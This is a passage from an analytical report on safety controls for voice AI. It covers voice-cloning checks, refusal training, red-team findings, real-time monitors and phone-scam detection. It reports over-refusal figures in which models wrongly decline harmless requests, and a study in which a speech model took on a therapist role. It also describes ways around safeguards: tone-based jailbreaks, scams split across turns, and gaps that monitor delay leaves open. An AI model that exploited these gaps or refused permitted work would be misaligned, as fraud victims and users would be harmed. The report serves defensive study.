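At least one of the four, Speechify, had changed little by the following summer. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to act against the company. The federation and law students from UCLA had opened accounts to test the service. Speechify now showed customers a script to read aloud, but it accepted a recording of any other words, and customers could skip the script by uploading a file. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone deliver the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall. They also had cloned and ready-made voices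 read scam scripts, including one from a grandchild in jail, and no filter stopped them. A complaint presents one side, but anyone could repeat these simple tests.

OpenAI is stricter about recordings and requires two. In one, the speaker reads a set sentence of consent, available in 16 languages, and the request fails if the speaker changes the wording. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. OpenAI rejects the request if the two speakers don't match. It widened access to its Custom Voices product in December 2025, but only to "eligible customers" (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*), who still have to apply through the sales team.

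Asking for both recordings fixes the weakness in Speechify's procedure, because a stranger's consent can't be used to clone someone else's voice. But the sentence is the same for every customer, not unique as Consumer Reports recommends, so a convincing clone made elsewhere might pass both checks. Screening customers is therefore the more important barrier.

OpenAI also lets every API customer create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, which requires no recording and no consent. The customer can specify accent, apparent age, pitch, timbre and pace. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person or fictional character, and warns that the resulting voices may not be unique. Nobody can precisely clone a private individual's voice this way, but a customer might, after repeated attempts, produce a fair likeness of a well-known voice without typing the name.

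Other providers differ in whether they ask for recorded consent. Microsoft includes a step for adding it in its personal voice product. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) tested commercial cloning services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, which required only an audio upload.

### Blocked lists

ElevenLabs supplements the tick box with a list of blocked voices. According to its *What are No-Go Voices?*, the company detects and prevents clones that approximate the voices of prominent public figures, and it may respond to misuse by banning the customer or cooperating with the authorities. Biometric Update reports that ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports the list covers hundreds of people, and also mentioned customer screening and a "voice CAPTCHA".

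A list of blocked voices protects only the people on it. In a 2024 test that Michigan Public reported, ElevenLabs blocked clones of American and British politicians but produced the voices of Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton. Distress scams clone the voices of private individuals, such as the target's grandson, whom such a list would not include.

A long list of protected voices also causes false matches. If a provider compares each upload with 500 embeddings, and a voice that isn't on the list has a 0.1 per cent chance of matching each one, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39 per cent. The provider must then require a much closer match, so it will miss more voices that are on the list.

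Kato measured a related problem with 1,168 Japanese voice actors. A general-purpose network for English speech, using a single threshold, wrongly linked about half of the clones of people outside the group to an actor in it. At the same threshold, it missed 32 per cent of the clones that one program had made of the actors. A network trained on Japanese voice actors reduced the wrongful links to between 1.5 and 10 per cent. Trained voices resemble each other more than ordinary ones do, and Kato was tracing finished clones, whereas a blocked list screens the recording that a customer uploads, so the figures don't apply directly to blocked lists. Kato's advice that a system should be able to abstain and pass the case to a human reviewer still applies.

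### Models that anyone can run

All of these controls depend on a company that stands between the customer and the model. Open-weight models don't need one, because anyone can download their trained parameters. Moshi is one example. *Moshi* (2024) presents it as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model, with a practical delay of 200 milliseconds, and Hugging Face's *Model Card for Moshi* accompanies a downloadable version. The developer can train an open-weight model to keep to one voice, but somebody else can train it further. A classifier like OpenAI's is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can leave it out.

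Cloning software is available in the same way. Kato made the study's clones with public systems, including Seed-VC and GPT-SoVITS. A fraudster could use one of these as the synthesiser in a chained voice agent without needing a voice company's permission. Adapting a model to a new voice can also be quick. Saygili and colleagues found that about two minutes of extra training made a clone markedly closer to the speaker than instant cloning did. They released their data but kept the model's weights private.

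People can instead try to protect their recordings before publishing them. *E2E-VGuard* alters a recording so that a cloning model learns the wrong voice. On the three commercial services, this reduced the clones' average similarity to the speaker from 0.689 to 0.203. The method can't help anyone whose unaltered recordings are already online, and the developer of a cloning tool may find a way to undo the changes.

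### Voices that sound alike

A voice can resemble a real person's even if nobody copied that person. In May 2024, many listeners thought Sky, one of ChatGPT's five original voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson said friends and family had noticed the likeness too. In September 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invited her to voice ChatGPT, and she had declined. He asked again on 10 May 2024, three days before the company presented GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2024), Johansson said OpenAI took Sky down "reluctantly" after her lawyers asked how the company had made the voice.

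OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of a different professional actress, whom it had cast before it approached Johansson. It said the actors had recorded their voices in June and July 2023. A Washington Post article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, supports this account. The actress's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client, and the Post found the actress's natural voice in her first voice test identical to Sky. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not clone Johansson's voice, but it doesn't show whether any resemblance to her made Sky more attractive to the people who chose it. Altman's second invitation to Johansson shows that the company still wanted her voice.

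None of the technical safeguards would have flagged Sky, because it was an approved preset and the voice's owner had consented. Measuring the similarity would not have resolved the dispute either. Kato points out that a company could properly license one actor's voice and still face a claim from another actor whom the clone resembles. Human listeners are also unreliable judges. In a preliminary study by Hayashi and colleagues, which Kato also cites, 798 regular viewers of an online performer compared pairs of acted voices. When one voice was the performer's and the other was someone else's, 56 per cent accepted the two as the same person.

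The law protects people's voices only in part. When the US Copyright Office reviewed the subject in July 2024, no federal statute directly addressed unauthorised copying of a voice, and the main remedies were civil. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended the state's right of publicity to cover voices and tools whose primary purpose is cloning them. As Kato reads the act, liability comes from unauthorised use or distribution, not from cloning alone. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify has breached this act, digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State, and the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Japan has no statute on the matter. Its courts recognise a right of publicity, derived from a case about a pop duo's persona, but none has yet applied it to a voice. Such rights can help an actor who knows whom to sue, as Johansson did. If an anonymous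 caller clones someone's voice to ask a grandparent for bail, that person's only practical claim may be against the cloning company.

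## Training speech models to refuse, and what red teams found

A model that speaks only in approved voices can still use them to read out a scam script. Developers first try to prevent this through post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text and sound from large collections of data. In this stage, they train the model on examples of good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. Trained refusals suit live speech because they add no delay and the listener never hears a harmful reply. But training only makes refusals likely, so developers need to measure how often the model fails to refuse and how often it refuses when it shouldn't.

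### Refusals learned in text

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests in text, and in 2024 it tested whether the model also refused spoken ones. OpenAI used Voice Engine to turn the prompts from its existing written safety tests into speech, and played the recordings to GPT-4o. A text classifier then scored transcripts of the spoken replies. GPT-4o gave a safe response to 95 per cent of the prompts in text and 93 per cent in audio. It also wrongly refused 19 per cent of acceptable requests in text and 18 per cent in audio.

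The refusals probably carried over because GPT-4o handles text and sound in one network. If a spoken request and its written equivalent produce similar internal states, a model that learns to refuse one will tend to refuse the other. In a chained system, refusals hardly need to carry over, since the language model receives text either way.

The two-point gap means that unsafe responses rose from 5 to 7 in every 100, an increase of 40 per cent. The gap could be due to chance, and readers can't rule this out because OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts. With 500 prompts in each form, the margin of error on the difference would be up to about three points.

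OpenAI also tested whether the user's voice affected what the model refused. It generated the spoken prompts in three of its own preset voices and in 27 English voices based on speakers from a wide range of countries, and found no overall difference. All of these voices were synthetic, so the test covered accents better than it covered how people speak when they are upset or in a hurry.

OpenAI set stricter limits on speech than on text for some content. It restricted erotic and violent speech because it thought such content could be more evocative or harmful when spoken. It also told the model not to sing at all during the first limited trial of ChatGPT's voice mode, to avoid reproducing copyrighted songs.

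### Naming speakers and judging voices

A user can also play a recording to the model and ask who is speaking, a request that has no equivalent in text. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse if the voice is the only evidence, because identifying people by voice could expose private individuals and help with surveillance. The model may answer if the words themselves identify the speaker, for example when someone states their name.

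GPT-4o is also allowed to recognise a famous quotation. If an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", it should name Abraham Lincoln as the source, but it should refuse to identify a celebrity from a recording of them reading a random sentence. In effect, the model may name someone when a person who had only the transcript could do so.

Users may also ask the model to judge a person by their voice. OpenAI wants GPT-4o to refuse to guess traits that nobody could determine from the audio, such as intelligence, religion, political views or criminal history. For traits that a voice might plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality, the model should answer cautiously, for example by saying that the speaker sounds as if they have a British accent.

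The table compares an early version of GPT-4o with the one OpenAI released.

| Correct behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answers when identification is allowed, as with famous quotations | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles questions about personal traits properly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Post-training reduced improper identifications from 17 in 100 to 2 in 100. The released model still wrongly refused 17 per cent of the permitted questions. This seems acceptable, because someone who asks about a quotation can look it up, but an anonymous caller can't undo being named by the model.

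The result for personal traits is harder to interpret because the score combines both kinds of question. The remaining 16 per cent of errors could be guesses about people's intelligence or needless refusals to describe an accent, and the guesses would be much worse.

A model that refuses to identify a speaker may still be able to do so. Training it to refuse may leave its internal record of the voice intact, and anyone who bypasses that training could use it.

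### Two red-team programmes

Developers use prepared tests to measure known faults and rely on red teams to find others. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke a total of 45 languages. Their fields included linguistics, psychology, finance and child safety. They looked for many problems, including fraud and impersonation.

The red teaming ran in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first, ten people tested an early version of the model in single exchanges. Thirty then tested a version with some safeguards, partly in longer conversations, and 65 tested a more complete version. In the final phase, 65 testers used the real iPhone app and talked to the model in real time. Earlier testers had worked through an internal tool, so testers probably had the least time to find faults that depend on timing, such as those caused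 by interruptions.

OpenAI based several of its scored tests on what the red teams found. The testers also got GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories. Text models do this too, but some testers worried that an emotive voice would make the falsehoods more convincing. OpenAI's persuasion study only partly addresses this worry because it measured shifts in party preference rather than belief in false claims.

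OpenAI had internal and external testers red-team GPT-Live in three rounds, without safeguards outside the model. The first round tested a version with no safety training as a baseline, and the other two followed as OpenAI improved the training. The testers covered scams, manipulation, impersonation, speaker identification, personal traits, childlike voices, distorted audio, self-harm and emotional reliance.

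This is a better test of training than GPT-4o's final phase, because no outside filter could hide the model's failures to refuse. But OpenAI concludes that its mitigations are "robust" without publishing supporting figures, and the card gives no result for scams and manipulation.

### GPT-Live's scores on deliberately hard prompts

GPT-Live's card gives scores for two new sets of spoken tests. OpenAI based one set on recordings from ChatGPT users who had agreed to share their audio. For the other, it used its safety policies to write prompts about difficult or rare cases, then converted them to speech. Each cell in the table shows the share of responses that were safe, first for the older model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and then for the GPT-Live model that replaced it.

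| Category | Real users, main model | Real users, mini model | Synthetic prompts, main model | Synthetic prompts, mini model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
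| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

In illicit behaviour, the category most relevant to phone fraud, the main model's rate of unsafe responses to real users' prompts fell from 26 per cent to 3 per cent. OpenAI doesn't report fraud separately, so GPT-Live's rate for scam requests could be higher or lower than 3 per cent.

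OpenAI built the first set around cases that the older models handled badly and aimed the second at the areas where it expected them to do worst, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail in real use. Ordinary conversations are mostly harmless. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a request for illicit help and the model mishandled 3 per cent of those, 3 conversations in 100,000 would include an unsafe answer of this kind. OpenAI doesn't report in the card how common such requests are.

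A persistent fraudster, however, will do better than the table suggests. If each attempt has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or 46 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one. But a fraudster who finds a wording that works can reuse it on every call.

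Choosing prompts that the old model handled badly also favours the new one. Suppose two models each fail on 5 per cent of prompts, independently. If a tester keeps only the prompts on which the old model failed, the old model scores 0 and the new one 95 per cent, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI's selection was much less extreme, since the older models still responded safely to between 60 and 97 per cent of the real users' prompts, depending on the category. But the selection probably still accounts for part of the improvement.

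The result for emotional reliance is more worrying than it looks because the main model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on a set whose design favoured it. OpenAI reports that the drop isn't statistically significant. On the synthetic prompts, the same model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. Clear, purpose-written prompts may be easier to recognise than a real conversation in which somebody gradually comes to depend on the model. OpenAI says the real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that failures in them can be subtler and less severe.

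### Tone, noise and interruptions

In the GPT-4o tests, OpenAI scored only the words of the reply, except when it was testing the sound, as in its tests for voice cloning. A reply such as "You need to pay today" would therefore have passed even if a menacing voice turned it from a reminder into a threat.

Tone can also affect whether the model refuses. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, found that changing only the delivery of harmful requests, and not the words, could make speech models much more likely to comply. A test that uses one calm synthetic voice for every prompt would miss this weakness. A filter that checks only the transcript would also miss it, because the words do not change.

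GPT-Live received the synthetic prompts as audio. For the real users' recordings, OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated it, but does not make clear whether the model received the audio or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test left out the speakers' tone, hesitation and background noise.

Poor sound may also weaken refusals. OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o became less safe when the incoming audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes. It reported the same for interruptions, intentional or not, while the model was speaking. The company published no rates for these effects and described the safeguards against them as undeveloped or still in progress.

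All of these conditions are common on the telephone. An ordinary phone line carries a narrower range of frequencies than an app, people answer in cars and kitchens, and a loudspeaker can feed the agent's own voice back into the call. Full-duplex models also make interruptions a normal part of conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* describes the model as better at handling interruptions, background noise and silence, but that description is about the flow of conversation. A model can keep talking smoothly in a noisy room while refusing less reliably. The GPT-Live red team did test distorted audio, which may have addressed the problem, but the card gives no results from those tests.

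### What the system cards cover

OpenAI's newer card gives more detail about harmful content than the GPT-4o card did, and less about risks specific to speech.

| Subject | GPT-4o card (August 2024) | GPT-Live card (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in speech | One overall score in the main comparison | Scores for up to eight categories |
| Identifying speakers | Scores | Red-team category, no scores |
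| Inferring personal traits | Score | Red-team category, no scores |
| Scams and impersonation | Red-team category, no refusal scores | Red-team category, no refusal scores |
| Noise and interruptions | Anecdotal evidence | Distorted audio in red teaming, no scores |
| Acceptable requests wrongly refused | Score | No score |
| Phone calls | Focus on ChatGPT | Not covered |

The cards therefore don't show whether GPT-Live is better than GPT-4o at declining to identify a speaker. Readers also can't compare GPT-4o's 0.93 for safe spoken responses with GPT-Live's 0.97 for illicit behaviour, because the prompts were different. GPT-Live's tables compare it only with OpenAI's earlier voice models, so they are of little use to a calling platform choosing between OpenAI and a competitor.

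A more capable model needs more reliable refusals because its unsafe answers may be more useful. The DeepLearning.AI article *One model talks, another one thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2 per cent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while its predecessor scored 45.3 per cent.

The scores in the GPT-Live card are for the model working with OpenAI's own background models, so they may not apply when a developer connects a different one.

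The July figures don't cover OpenAI's latest voice model either, GPT-Live-1.1, which has a separate card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. It recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). Both improvements would help a clinic's agent take down a date of birth and keep to its script, but they would help a fraudster's agent collect a bank code just as much, unless the model refused the script. The newsletter *Model Drop* mentions a system card and a "Medium" risk rating for GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released to developers in May 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

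A harmful phone call also differs from these tests in who makes the request. In a typical safety test, the person talking to the model asks for something harmful. On a fraudulent outbound call, that person is the victim and asks for nothing improper. The harmful instructions come from the calling platform's customer, who wrote them in advance. The model has to refuse the customer's script before the call, or detect during the call that it is deceiving someone. Neither card reports a score for this situation.

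Testing whole calls would matter because each step of a scam script can be harmless on its own. A bank's real agent might also greet a customer, mention a suspicious payment and ask a security question. In Badhe's simulations, models refused most requests for a complete scam, but far fewer when the agent spread the scam over a conversation. A high refusal rate for single requests may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model responds to a caller who reveals the purpose gradually.

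### The cost of stricter refusals

A developer who makes a model refuse more harmful requests will also make it refuse more harmless ones. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, measured this trade-off in ten open-source models that accept speech. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to audio and tried two defences that don't require retraining the model: VoiceShield, a classifier that screens incoming speech, and extra safety instructions in the model's prompt. The table shows averages over the ten models and, for attacks, over five methods of getting past the models' training.

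| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| Input classifier | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Safety instructions | 6.4% | 46.1% |

The safety instructions stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had succeeded without them, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests. The classifier stopped about a third of the attacks and caused fewer wrongful refusals. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the classifier caused 1.7 additional wrongful refusals for each attack it stopped and the instructions caused 1.6, although Feng and colleagues call the classifier more precise. Both ratios would probably be higher on a real phone line, where harmless requests far outnumber attacks.

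The refusal rates would probably be lower on ordinary calls. The harmless requests came from JailbreakBench, a test collection that deliberately matches them in subject to the harmful ones, and few people who phone a dentist ask anything that resembles a harmful request. A pharmacy's agent would wrongly refuse more often, because callers routinely ask about doses and overdoses. So would a bank's agent that has to discuss fraud with customers who may be victims of it.

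The classifier also took 0.136 seconds to check each request, more than half of GPT-4o's fastest response time. Blocking a request saved time overall because the model didn't have to compose an answer, but honest callers whose requests passed had to wait slightly longer.

Feng and colleagues tested no commercial or full-duplex systems, so their percentages can't be applied to GPT-Live. Their results still show that a safety score needs a matching figure for wrongful refusals, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for avoiding unsafe answers. GPT-Live's large gains over its predecessor could come from more accurate refusals, more frequent refusals, or both, and its card doesn't report how many acceptable requests it turned down.

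## Checking a conversation while it is being spoken

Training does not prevent every unsafe reply, so developers also run separate programs that monitor each conversation as it happens. A monitor converts each stretch of sound to text or to measurements of the sound itself. A classifier then scores the result for risk, and the monitor acts if the score passes a threshold.

OpenAI runs such checks on both sides of a GPT-Live conversation. When a check finds something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation. If a teenager shows signs of suicidal intent, OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. OpenAI's descriptions of these checks and of the classifiers that can halt a Realtime API session include no figures for delay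 or accuracy.

Speech models seldom interrupt a speaker unprompted. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models interrupt when the situation calls for it, such as when there is a danger at home or in a car. Four commercial models, including GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, did so in 0 to 8.8 per cent of the cases that called for it. The study didn't include GPT-Live.

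### How many words get through

Speech at 150 words a minute is 2.5 words a second. If the sound stops *L* seconds after a reply turns unsafe, the listener hears about 2.5*L* unsafe words. With a one-second lag, the listener hears two or three, which is enough for an insult or a wrong dose.

The lag includes the time to transcribe the speech, classify it and silence the voice. Silencing the voice can take the longest. In Dong and colleagues' test, the four commercial models kept talking for 1.6 to 2.4 seconds, or four to six words, after a user interrupted them. A monitor's instruction to stop may work faster or slower than a human interruption. A platform that relays the sound can avoid the wait by cutting off playback. GPT-Live then keeps talking, unheard, until it stops on its own, according to LiveKit, whose software connects applications to voice models.

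Some systems generate a reply faster than the voice can speak it, so the monitor can start checking the text before it is spoken. In the Realtime API, a developer's own checks run by default on every 100 characters of the reply's transcript. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, these checks can often stop unsafe speech before the user hears it.

A hundred characters is about 17 words, or seven seconds of speech. If the transcript appears four times as fast as the voice speaks and each check takes half a second, the result for the first 100 characters arrives after 2.25 seconds, when the listener has already heard five or six words. The result for the next 100 arrives after four seconds, well before the voice reaches them. The opening words of each reply are therefore the hardest to stop. GPT-Live probably gives a monitor less time to check words before they are spoken, because it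 decides many times a second whether to keep talking, so generating far ahead would have little benefit.

The alternative is to hold back the sound until it passes a check. GPT-4o responds in 0.32 seconds on average, so a one-second hold would make the pause about four times as long. On a phone call, the other person may think the line has gone dead, or start talking again just as the reply begins.

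The delay also depends on how much speech the monitor needs before it can judge. *SentGuard* (2026) checks a language model's text one sentence at a time, with a short buffer. That works well on a screen, but a 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say, so a model that generates speech no faster than it speaks would have to stay silent for six seconds before saying it. For most applications, OpenAI recommends checking while the model speaks. If a developer holds speech back and then discards it, the discarded words remain in the model's record of the conversation, so the model may later refer to something the caller never heard.

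### Speed and accuracy

*Predict, Don't React* (2026), a study of text monitors, compares the time a monitor takes per decision with the time the language model takes to produce each piece of text. By the same comparison, a monitor for speech at 150 words a minute has 0.4 seconds to check each word before the next one arrives.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the company Emvo that is well within this limit. It works directly on the sound, without waiting for a transcript. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a slower but broader system that runs two checks in parallel. One detects sounds such as gunshots and screams, as well as a child's or celebrity's voice, while the other transcribes the speech and checks the words. Rules then combine the results, so the system can, for example, block sexual content in a child's voice. Kang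 and colleagues compared it with general-purpose models they had instructed to act as monitors.

| Monitor | Time to decide | Words spoken meanwhile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceSHIELD-Small | 0.09–0.12 s | Less than 1 | 99.2% |
| AudioGuard | 1.4 s | 3.6 | 87.1% |
| GPT-Audio | 2.5 s | 6.4 | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 3.2 s | 8.1 | 74.0% |

Ranjan and colleagues measured VoiceSHIELD's accuracy with a different and probably easier test. They used English clips that actors had recorded in a studio, and did not test telephone sound. The classifier caught 293 of 300 attacks on a voice agent, such as attempts to extract passwords, and wrongly flagged one of 647 harmless clips. False alarms would still add up over a long call. If the other person speaks enough to fill 15 clips and errors are independent, about 2.3 per cent of honest calls would raise a false alarm. The classifier screens what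 people say to an agent, so these results don't show whether it would protect a person from an agent that calls them.

AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 depends partly on the choice of tests. Its average lead is 13 points across all seven tests, but 4 points without the three that Kang and colleagues created. The researchers ran AudioGuard on their own hardware but reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, which adds to those models' delay.

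All four systems judged finished clips, and their response times were measured from the point when they had the whole clip. On a live call, a monitor has to wait for the end of a phrase or judge an incomplete one. Two of the seven attacks that VoiceSHIELD missed were less than two seconds long, which suggests that short fragments are harder to judge.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript leaves out tone, and it can also leave out signs of the speaker's age or surroundings, such as a crowded street. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) points out that these can change the right response to identical words. Giving the monitor the audio may not be enough, because earlier studies reviewed in *VoxSafeBench* found that audio models rely heavily on the words and often miss emotion and sarcasm.

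Transcription errors can make unsafe speech harder to detect. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested automated safety judges on 24,000 synthetic spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn. One judge read only text and scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). At the severity level this judge detected least well, the unsafe turn lowered its score by an average of 0.457 with exact transcripts, but by only about 0.28 with transcripts from Whisper, a widely used transcription program, even though Whisper got just 2 to 5 per cent of the words in the unsafe turns wrong.

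Ivry and Watanabe's explanation is that a few words carry most of the evidence, so a small transcription error can remove it. Suppose a monitor needs three particular words to recognise a threat. If transcription errors are independent, the transcript contains all three 94 per cent of the time at a word error rate of 2 per cent, 73 per cent at 10 per cent and 51 per cent at 20 per cent. A speaker whose accent the program transcribes badly therefore gets less protection. They may also cause more false alarms, if the program turns an innocent word into a suspicious one. VoiceSHIELD's only false alarm came from a clip with a non-native accent and two people talking at once.

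Live speech is harder to transcribe accurately because the program has to produce text without waiting for the words that follow. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) reports that programs built for finished recordings often become less accurate on live speech as the permitted delay shrinks. The paper's model, which was trained for live transcription in 13 languages, has a delay of less than a second and matches the quality those programs achieve on finished recordings.

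The classifier also has to understand each language. Kang and colleagues trained AudioGuard's text classifier only on English examples, and it still outperformed the untrained version in all 17 languages they tested. But they made the non-English speech with machine translation and synthetic voices, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the classifier handles regional accents.

### Harm that builds up over several turns

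A monitor that checks each turn separately can miss harm that builds up gradually. Badhe's simulated scams showed the same weakness in models, and *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found it in all three language models it tested.

A monitor can address this by keeping track of earlier turns. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that condenses each turn into a compact representation, compares the turns, and returns to the details only when necessary. On 14,038 text conversations, it achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94 out of 1. It scored 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and had half the rate of false alarms. The design would suit long calls because the monitor wouldn't have to reread the whole transcript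 after every turn, but it hasn't yet been shown to work on speech.

This kind of harm can occur even when the user isn't an attacker. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) had a synthetic voice describe a mental health problem to OpenAI's gpt-realtime over seven turns. In the last turn, the voice asked the model to be its therapist or to keep it company, for example by checking in every day. The model accepted in 58 per cent of the 38 spoken conversations. The request to check in every day seems harmless on its own, but the user had already described their distress and said they had told nobody else. Kim and colleagues didn't test requests made at the start of a conversation, so it is unclear whether the build-up made the model more willing to accept.

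The model's voice was also faster, lower and quieter in the last turn than in the first three, which a transcript would not show. Part of that change may reflect the content, because the early turns were mostly requests for information.

### Reviewing accounts after the call

A developer can also look for abuse after a call has ended. The monitor can then use the final transcript and compare many calls, but this is too late to help the person who took the first abusive call.

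| When the check runs | What it can prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before playback | Any of the unsafe speech | A pause before the reply |
| During speech | The rest of the reply, and actions awaiting approval | The listener hears the first few words |
| After the call | Later calls from the same account | The harm on this call has already happened |

OpenAI applies the same account monitoring and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the process for GPT-5 and later models. A classifier sorts requests by risk, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. This process would be slow to stop telephone fraud, since an agent that places 1,000 calls a day would make 7,000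 in seven days.

OpenAI can act against one user instead of a whole organisation if the developer labels each user's sessions with a stable identifier. A calling platform could give each of its business customers an identifier, so that OpenAI could block a fraudulent customer without cutting off the others. But identifiers are optional, and the platform has to send them again for every Realtime session. OpenAI currently describes these blocks as a response to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so it isn't clear that fraudulent calls would lead to one. The platform would also have to stop a blocked customer from signing up again under another name.

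### When the person at risk is not the user

Several of GPT-Live's interventions assume that the person who needs help is using the app. Someone who receives a call has no screen showing support resources and no linked account through which OpenAI could reach a parent, so any help during the call has to be spoken.

If a patient tells a dental practice's reminder agent that they want to die, ending the call would abandon them when they most need help. A platform could instead have the agent give the number of a crisis line or transfer the call to a person who has agreed to take such calls.

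If the agent is the source of the danger, ending the call is usually right, but the person who was called won't know what happened if the line suddenly goes silent. They may assume the connection failed and answer when the same number rings again. A platform could play a short recorded message saying that it ended the call for safety reasons, and then block any automatic retry. The message should be careful about blaming the caller, since some alarms will be false and the caller may be legitimate, such as the person's clinic.

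Monitoring also reduces privacy, because it processes both people's speech, including health or bank details, even on calls where nothing is wrong. Some US states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it. OpenAI does not store GPT-Live recordings by default. If a developer turns storage on, recordings contain both sides of the call and stay available for 30 days. OpenAI suggests a disclosure that the call "may be recorded for quality and training purposes", and advises developers to play a prepared clip if the wording must be exact. A platform that needs consent should start recording only after the called person has heard the disclosure and agreed, so it can't keep their first words. The suggested disclosure also leaves out that software is checking the conversation for safety. Deleting the audio soon after the call would protect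 honest callers, but it would also remove evidence that a reviewer might need to confirm abuse or correct a false alarm.

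## Recognising a scam from what is said on a call

Each line of a scam script can sound harmless by itself, so a scam detector has to identify suspicious combinations of claims and requests before the person called pays or reads out a code.

### Signals of a scam

Phone scams vary in their stories but share a few features. The caller claims to be someone in authority, such as a bank employee or police officer, and says something bad will happen unless the person acts at once. They ask for secrecy, or give a reason not to hang up, so the person doesn't check the story with anyone else. Then they ask for a security code, a password or an unusual kind of payment. In an example from Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the caller wants gift cards to complete a delivery. Some callers move the conversation to a messaging app, where the telephone company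 can't follow it.

The invented call below shows how suspicion can build. The third column is a made-up estimate of how many times more common each signal is in scams than in honest calls. If one call in 1,000 is a scam, the odds of a scam start at 1 to 999, and each signal multiplies them by the number in that column.

| Caller's words | Signal | Times more common in scams | Chance that the call is a scam |
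|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm calling from your bank's fraud team." | Authority | 20 | 2% |
| "Someone is taking money from your account right now." | Urgency | 3 | 6% |
| "Don't tell your branch, because the staff may be involved." | Secrecy | 20 | 55% |
| "Please read me the code we just sent you." | Request for a code | 10 | 92% |
| "I'll message you the details of a safe account." | New channel, unusual payment | 20 | 99.6% |

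A detector that warns when the estimated probability of a scam reaches 50 per cent would act before the caller asks for the code. Waiting for 95 per cent would raise fewer false alarms, but the person might already have read the code out. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes earlier work by Shen and colleagues that found the same trade-off between accuracy and timely warnings.

The calculation treats the signals as independent, which they are not. A call about fraud is usually urgent whether or not it is genuine, so urgency adds little evidence once the caller has mentioned the fraud team. A detector that counts both signals in full will be too confident.

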